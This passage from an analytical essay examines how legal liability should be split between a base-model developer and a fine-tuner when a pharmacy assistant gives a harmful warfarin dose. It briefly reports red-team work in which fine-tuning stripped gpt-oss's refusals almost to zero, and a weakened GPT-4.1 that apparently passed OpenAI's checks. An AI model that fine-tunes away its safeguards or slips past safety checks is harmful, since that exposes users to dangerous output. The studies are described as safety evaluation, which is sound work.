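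The store would be most useful for hosted models, because copies of popular open models are already widespread. Developers of hosted models also have the strongest commercial reasons to keep their weights private, and probably few of them would join without the presumption. The deposit should include any filters and standing instructions, since the weights alone may not reproduce the answers customers received. The store could also supply the other base models needed to test whether A's model is unusually fragile.

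### From a failure rate to one injury

A failure rate is measured over thousands of answers, so it may not show what caused the one that hurt the patient. In the invented example, 2.7 of the 3.1 points, or 87% of the errors, appeared after fine-tuning. Civil claimants usually have to prove only that something is more likely than not, but even 87% may not be enough to show that B's training caused this error, because the patient may have asked the kind of question that A's model always got wrong.

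The expert should therefore replay the patient's own conversation many times on both models, with the instructions and settings the pharmacy was using that day. If B's assistant gives the five-tablet answer in 400 of 1,000 replays and A's model never does, B's training is almost certainly a factual cause of the error. The expert should also fine-tune C's model in the same way and repeat the test. If that model gives the five-tablet answer about as often, the cause is probably in B's data. If it never does, something about A's model contributed as well.

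This is only possible if the pharmacy kept the conversation. A patient's memory of the question may not be good enough, because a small change in wording can change the answer.

### What each party should test and keep

Before releasing a model that others will adapt, A should fine-tune copies of it and test them. OpenAI did part of this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues criticised developers for testing only the version they release, since attackers can fine-tune open models. They rewarded a near-final copy of gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell almost to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. These copies generally scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company did not consider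 highly dangerous in either area. That result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

These experiments concern misuse by criminals, and the gpt-oss model card likewise calls for testing how "a malicious party" could modify a model. Neither document reports what happens when an honest company, such as a pharmacy, fine-tunes gpt-oss on ordinary business data, which is the evidence the patient would need. Wallace and colleagues also did not give competing models the same training, so their results can't show whether gpt-oss is more fragile than other models.

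Testing for ordinary fine-tuning should cost much less than simulating a well-funded attacker. A could fine-tune its model on customer-service chats, summaries and medical questions, using several seeds for each, then check refusals and accuracy in the main languages its customers use. If A publishes test questions for fine-tuners, it should keep some questions private, because a model trained on the published ones may do better on them than on new ones.

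As *SafeTune* argues, the fine-tuner is usually in the best position to measure what its own training did, because the damage is in the model it deploys, not the one the base developer released.

| Party | What to test | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Copies fine-tuned on ordinary data, and copies trained to stop refusing; customers' models if it hosts the training | The released weights, earlier checkpoints, and the questions, answers and scores from every test |
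| Fine-tuner | The base model before training and every version afterwards; other base models if errors rise sharply | Both models if it holds the weights, and the result for each question |
| Deployer | Realistic questions in its patients' languages, before launch and after every update | Conversations, complaints, and the model version and instructions in use each day |

For each test, NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs of the questions, answers and grading, along with the model version, the company that served it, the test code version and all settings. The company matters because two companies can get different answers from the same model if, for example, one rounds the model's weights to save memory. NAAIMES wrote this guidance mainly for tests of what a model can do, but safety tests need the same records.

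B should run the tests on A's model before fine-tuning it, while the base model is certainly still available. If B finds dosing errors, it should report them to A, which could then correct the model for every other fine-tuner. After such a report, A could no longer say that it did not know about the fault.

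## How should responsibility be divided?

Good tests and records can establish what happened to a model, but someone still has to decide who should pay for any resulting harm. This is hardest when one company's model and another's data are each harmless alone but dangerous together. The main proposals divide responsibility according to the cost of precautions, the control each company had, or its role in the supply chain.

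### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often start with the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. If that party must pay for injuries, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation LawAI, calls this idea a foundation of tort law, the area of law that includes negligence and product liability.

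Suppose developer A's base model already confuses tablets with milligrams, and 40 companies have fine-tuned it for pharmacies. A could correct the model for $50,000, while the fine-tuners would have to spend $5,000 each, or $200,000 in total, so A should pay. If the error appears only after fine-tuner B trains the model on its conversations, B should pay, because it can catch the error more cheaply by testing its own assistant.

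Real cases are rarely so clear, because a court would need evidence of what each precaution would have cost and how many injuries it would have prevented. LawAI's paper describes a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. The paper suggests that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable errors, and users to prevent deliberate misuse. That suggestion is a good reason not to blame the warfarin patient, but it doesn't help a court choose between A and B.

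Opponents of liability for developers rely on the same principle. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* argues that a broker using a generic model can probably prevent breaches of securities law more cheaply than the model's developer. Similarly, B knows more about pharmacies than A does. But the argument is weak for an inherited fault, which B may not be able to see or trace.

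Making only one party liable also has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any that face no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar problem, in which a general-purpose developer chooses how much to spend on safety and performance, and a specialist company then adapts the product. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard at all.

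In an invented example with no rule, A contributes 6 units of safety and B adds 4, for a total of 10. A new rule then requires B to sell a product with at least 9 units. A cuts its contribution to 3, knowing that B must make up the difference, and B adds 6. B now contributes more than before, but the total has fallen from 10 to 9.

When suitable standards applied to both companies, each could invest knowing that the other had to do so too, and in some settings both ended up better off. One of the theoretical model's creators cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits or taxes. It gives a theoretical reason to avoid a rule that always holds the fine-tuner liable, because A would then have little reason to test how its AI model behaves after fine-tuning.

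### Regulating base developers first

Williams and colleagues focus more on preventing harm than on compensating for it. They would start by regulating the developers of powerful base models, who usually have more money and expertise. These developers would have to consider how others might modify their models, identify changes likely to create unacceptable risks, and add safeguards where feasible. Fine-tuners would at first get only voluntary guidance, such as advice to build only on documented models and to report incidents to the developer.

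Legal duties for fine-tuners might follow later, if enough harm turned out to come from modified models despite these measures. Even then, a fine-tuner would have duties only if it modified a regulated model and one of these conditions held:

- It knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
- It had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk.

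It would then have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the increase. A company that accidentally removed refusals by training on insurance forms would probably have no such duties. B might have them, because it deliberately trained its assistant to answer dosing questions, but only if A's model was powerful enough for the regime to cover it.

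Existing tort law would cover the remaining cases. Its advantage is that legislators don't have to predict every danger, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that injured people often lack the evidence they need and that courts develop the law slowly. They mention a presumption of responsibility as a possible reform but don't work out the details, so their proposal offers judges little guidance on how to divide damages in a particular case.

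Waiting for evidence of harm before regulating fine-tuners is cautious, but it works only if someone can trace the harm. If fine-tuners don't keep records, there may be no proven cases only because nobody could prove them.

### Charging according to control

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law should not treat fine-tuning as ordinary use, because it changes what a model can do and how risky it is. A fine-tuner would be liable because it controls those changes. Zhang would add a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process and separate liability for the training data. The fine-tuner would also have to disclose risks, keep records, and answer for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, even if it had not foreseen them itself.

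*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility for each failure to whoever controls the part of the system that failed. This works well when fine-tuning removes a safeguard, because testing the model before and after shows what changed, and the fine-tuner's records show how. It works less well when accurate training data combines badly with a hidden property of the original model, because the fine-tuner controlled the training and release but not that property. The paper adds that recording the fine-tuner as the system's owner should not make it responsible for parts it can't control. That is fair, but after fine-tuning there may be no separate part to examine.

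*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability can help establish that a company had a duty of care, but doesn't show how to divide fault among several companies. For example, both A and B could have foreseen that fine-tuning sometimes goes wrong.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) combines four principles for dividing responsibility: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Benefit means that companies that profit from AI should bear some of its costs, and capability means having the skills, money and access to fix a problem. The article is mainly about regulatory duties, though Teichmann expects control and foreseeability to influence courts too.

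If B downloaded A's weights, control points mostly to B, which chose the data and could test the result. So does foreseeability, since B knew patients would ask about doses. How much A benefits depends on how it makes money from a free model. Capability points to both, because A knows more about training and B can more easily hire a pharmacist. Teichmann suggests that a small company fine-tuning an open model for a narrow purpose should test that use and document the limits, leaving fundamental improvements to the original developer.

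That is a sensible division of work, but the four principles have no fixed weights, so they have the same weakness as Botero Arcila's list of factors. Teichmann also relies on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, to provide compensation for breaches of the AI Act.

| Proposal | Who pays or has duties | Main ground | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
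| Least-cost avoider | Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply | Incentives | The cost and likely effect of each party's precautions |
| Williams and colleagues | Base developers first; fine-tuners mainly under existing tort law | Resources and practical enforcement | Acceptable risk before release; after an injury, whatever tort law requires |
| Zhang | Fine-tuners, for the capabilities they change | Control | What changed, and what was objectively foreseeable |
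| Teichmann | Each party, according to its role | Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability | Evidence on all four, with no fixed weights |

### Dividing $1 million by failure rates

In the example with two base models, B's assistant got 3.1% of dosing questions wrong: 0.4 points from A's model, 0.5 from B's training on either base model, and 2.2 from the combination. Suppose the patient's damages are $1 million, the pharmacy is not at fault, and a court divides the damages in proportion to these rates. If k is the fraction of the combined effect that the court charges to A, then A's share is

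(0.4 + 2.2k) / 3.1.

| Who bears the combined effect | k | A owes | B owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | $129,000 | $871,000 |
| A and B equally | 0.5 | $484,000 | $516,000 |
| A | 1 | $839,000 | $161,000 |

A's bill varies by $710,000 depending on k. The test can't determine k, because removing either company's contribution removes the whole combined effect. An equal split treats the two companies symmetrically and matches the Shapley value, a standard game-theory method for dividing a joint result. But symmetry is a good reason for an equal split only if the companies were equally able to prevent the harm.

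Other facts could justify a different split. B should bear most of the combined effect if A's model is no more fragile than most, or if B downloaded the weights and skipped a simple test of the finished assistant. A should pay more if it knew that its model confused units after fine-tuning and kept quiet.

Courts usually divide damages by weighing how seriously each party was at fault and how strongly its conduct contributed to the injury. The failure rates are evidence only of causation. If A tested its model carefully and disclosed the 0.4% error rate, a jury in a negligence case might find that A was not at fault, and A would then owe nothing.

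Jurors may also divide fault in ways no test would predict. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases about generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked for new percentages. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had assigned fault to the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the company that deployed it.

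Much of this shift may be arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But in 26 of the 95 verdicts where the team could adjust for that, the victim or user still got more than a proportional share of the blame. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%, which could cost the victim $150,000 if damages were $1 million. The pharmacy patient is both the user and the victim, so blame shifted to either role would reduce the patient's compensation.

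The experiment did not divide fault between a base developer and a fine-tuner. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle that by contract. Such a contract is less realistic when the fine-tuner has downloaded a model under standard terms and has no money.

### When the fine-tuner can't pay

Suppose the court makes B bear the combined effect. B then owes $871,000 but has only $100,000. If each defendant pays only its own share, the patient receives $129,000 from A and $100,000 from B, a total of $229,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient receives the full $1 million. A pays $900,000 of it, about seven times its own share.

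Some states use a compromise in which only a defendant with at least 50% or 51% of the fault can owe the whole sum. The table uses a 50% threshold and shows what the patient recovers.

| Who bears the combined effect | Each pays its own share | Joint liability from 50% | Full joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $229,000 | $229,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A and B equally | $584,000 | $584,000 | $1,000,000 |
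| A | $939,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under full joint and several liability, A pays $900,000 in every row, so A and B gain nothing by arguing about the combined effect if B is almost bankrupt. The argument matters when B can pay or when the law limits A to its own share.

With a threshold, a tiny difference in test results can greatly change how much money the patient recovers. With an equal split, A's share is 48.4%, just below the 50% threshold. If C's fine-tuned model had given 40 wrong answers out of 5,000 instead of 45, the combined effect would have been 2.3 points and A's share would have been exactly 50%. That difference of five answers would increase the patient's recovery from $584,000 to $1 million. A court that used failure rates this way would be relying on more precision than the test provides.

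If the pharmacy is also at fault, it may have to cover part of B's unpaid share. Nguyen and colleagues found that American rules for dividing an unpaid share usually do so in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. In the earlier example, the jury put 30% of the fault on A, 60% on B and 10% on the pharmacy. If B cannot pay any of its $600,000 share, A and the pharmacy would divide that amount three to one. A would pay $750,000 in total and the pharmacy $250,000. If A had to cover all of B's share, it would pay $900,000. Some courts also make a claimant who was partly at fault bear part of the shortfall.

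Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally limit each defendant to its own share but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The best argument for joint and several liability is that the patient is the least able to check whether B is solvent. This argument is more convincing when A hosts the fine-tuning, because A can then choose its customers and require them to carry insurance, neither of which is possible for a developer that publishes weights.

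The risk of insolvency also affects how careful B is before anyone gets hurt. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can give a company that might go bankrupt too little reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it has. He is concerned with catastrophes that would bankrupt even the largest developers, but the same argument applies to a small fine-tuner that liability for a single serious injury could bankrupt.

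Suppose B has $100,000, and a $4,500 test would reduce the chance of a $1 million injury from 5% to 1%. The test is worthwhile for society because it prevents $40,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, B can lose only the $100,000 it has, so the test reduces its expected loss from $5,000 to $1,000. That $4,000 saving is less than the test costs, so B has a reason to skip it. Under negligence law, B would owe nothing if the test counted as reasonable care, so it would save the full $5,000 and have a reason to run the test. But anyone the assistant still injured would get nothing from B. Compulsory insurance might be a better answer if insurers charged less for assistants that had passed good tests.

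### Would liability deter open release?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor every derivative, so it may prefer to keep the model private if it could be liable for the derivatives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that claimants will often sue the base model's developer, and that judges and juries without technical expertise would end up setting the first safety standards.

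Open release can benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose a release would bring others $10 million in benefits, cause $1 million in expected harm and earn A nothing. If A had to pay for all the harm, it would not publish the model, even though publishing it would leave society $9 million better off. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law partly because it can take such benefits into account. Under negligence law, A would owe nothing if it took reasonable care in releasing the model.

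There is little direct evidence of how strong this deterrent is. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort law already applies to software unless a statute provides otherwise. OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral and Moonshot AI have all published weights under those conditions, so the present level of risk has not stopped open release. That doesn't show what a stricter law would do. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, for instance, a model's capabilities after fine-tuning help determine whether the bill covers it, so a developer might have to worry about capabilities that someone else added.

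Europe's new product liability rules may provide better evidence, since they cover commercial products but exempt open-source software supplied non-commercially. Researchers could compare what commercial and non-commercial developers release after December 2026.

### Can small fine-tuners afford to test?

Williams and colleagues note that regulation often burdens small companies more than large ones, and that about half of the technology start-ups that reached a billion-dollar valuation in 2024 worked on AI. Some fine-tuners might leave the market or ignore rules they couldn't afford to follow. Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint and several liability could slow innovation by small companies. They believe better safety would justify slower innovation, but their experiment measured neither.

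The evidence on computing costs favours testing. In the experiments on one-shot repair, restoring one model's refusals took about a minute of computing. Expert time costs more. A pharmacist who spent 30 seconds on each of 5,000 answers would need about 42 hours, although a program could check many of them because working out the correct number of tablets is simple arithmetic. These figures don't establish the cost of a full clinical evaluation, but B can hardly argue that it couldn't afford to ask the model any dosing questions.

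A small company shouldn't have to investigate how A trained the base model. But an exemption based only on the number of employees is hard to justify, because a wrong dose from a company with fifteen staff is just as dangerous as one from a larger company.

### Would base developers have to insure every use?

The fear that base developers would become insurers of everything people do with their models is justified if the law makes them strictly liable for all misuse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal from it. It seems wrong to make the developer pay just because its model helped the thief, and he expects virtually all courts to reject such a rule.

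None of the four proposals goes that far. If the court requires proof of a defect or carelessness, A owes nothing for a sound model that B misused, even if B is bankrupt. But the objection has some force when A is slightly at fault and B can't pay. In the worked example, A has 12.9% of the responsibility but pays 90% of the damages, which makes A something like B's insurer. A threshold for joint liability would prevent that, but it would leave the patient with much less.

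Juries might also find a rich developer slightly at fault just so the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar possibility by explaining joint and several liability to some participants and showing them how each percentage of fault would affect the payments. Of 58 verdicts that had previously assigned the deployer no fault, only two changed to assign it some. The finding is mildly reassuring, but the participants did not know which defendant had money, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

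The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *a guide to crafting a liability regime* that existing law already covers people who use AI to commit fraud or cause harm through negligence. This is a good argument against holding developers liable for deliberate misuse. But it doesn't help the patient if the fault was in A's model and B had no reasonable way to find it.

### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

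Under a safe harbour like the one Stanford Law School's post proposes, a developer that followed approved procedures would be presumed not to have been negligent. The risk is that companies would produce the right documents without making their models safer.

Some indirect evidence supports this objection. Han and Takahashi found that the makers' descriptions of public derivatives were a poor guide to safety, and the GPT-4.1 model that Zhang, He and colleagues had weakened apparently passed OpenAI's checks. Williams and colleagues also warn that if many more companies had to file detailed safety arguments, there might be too few experts to write them well and regulators would have less time to check each one.

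However, abolishing safe harbours might not improve testing, because liability alone can discourage developers from looking for risks. A presumption in favour of companies that test and disclose would give them a reason to look. Ramakrishnan thinks regulators or independent experts should also have the power to check whether developers are investigating risks properly, which would make it harder to qualify for the presumption with documents alone.

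The protection should cover only the faults that a company tested for in the version it released, and should end if the company ignored a problem it knew about. If B tested whether its assistant refused requests for weapons, that should count in B's favour in a case about weapons, but it should not protect B when the assistant tells a patient to take five tablets of warfarin.
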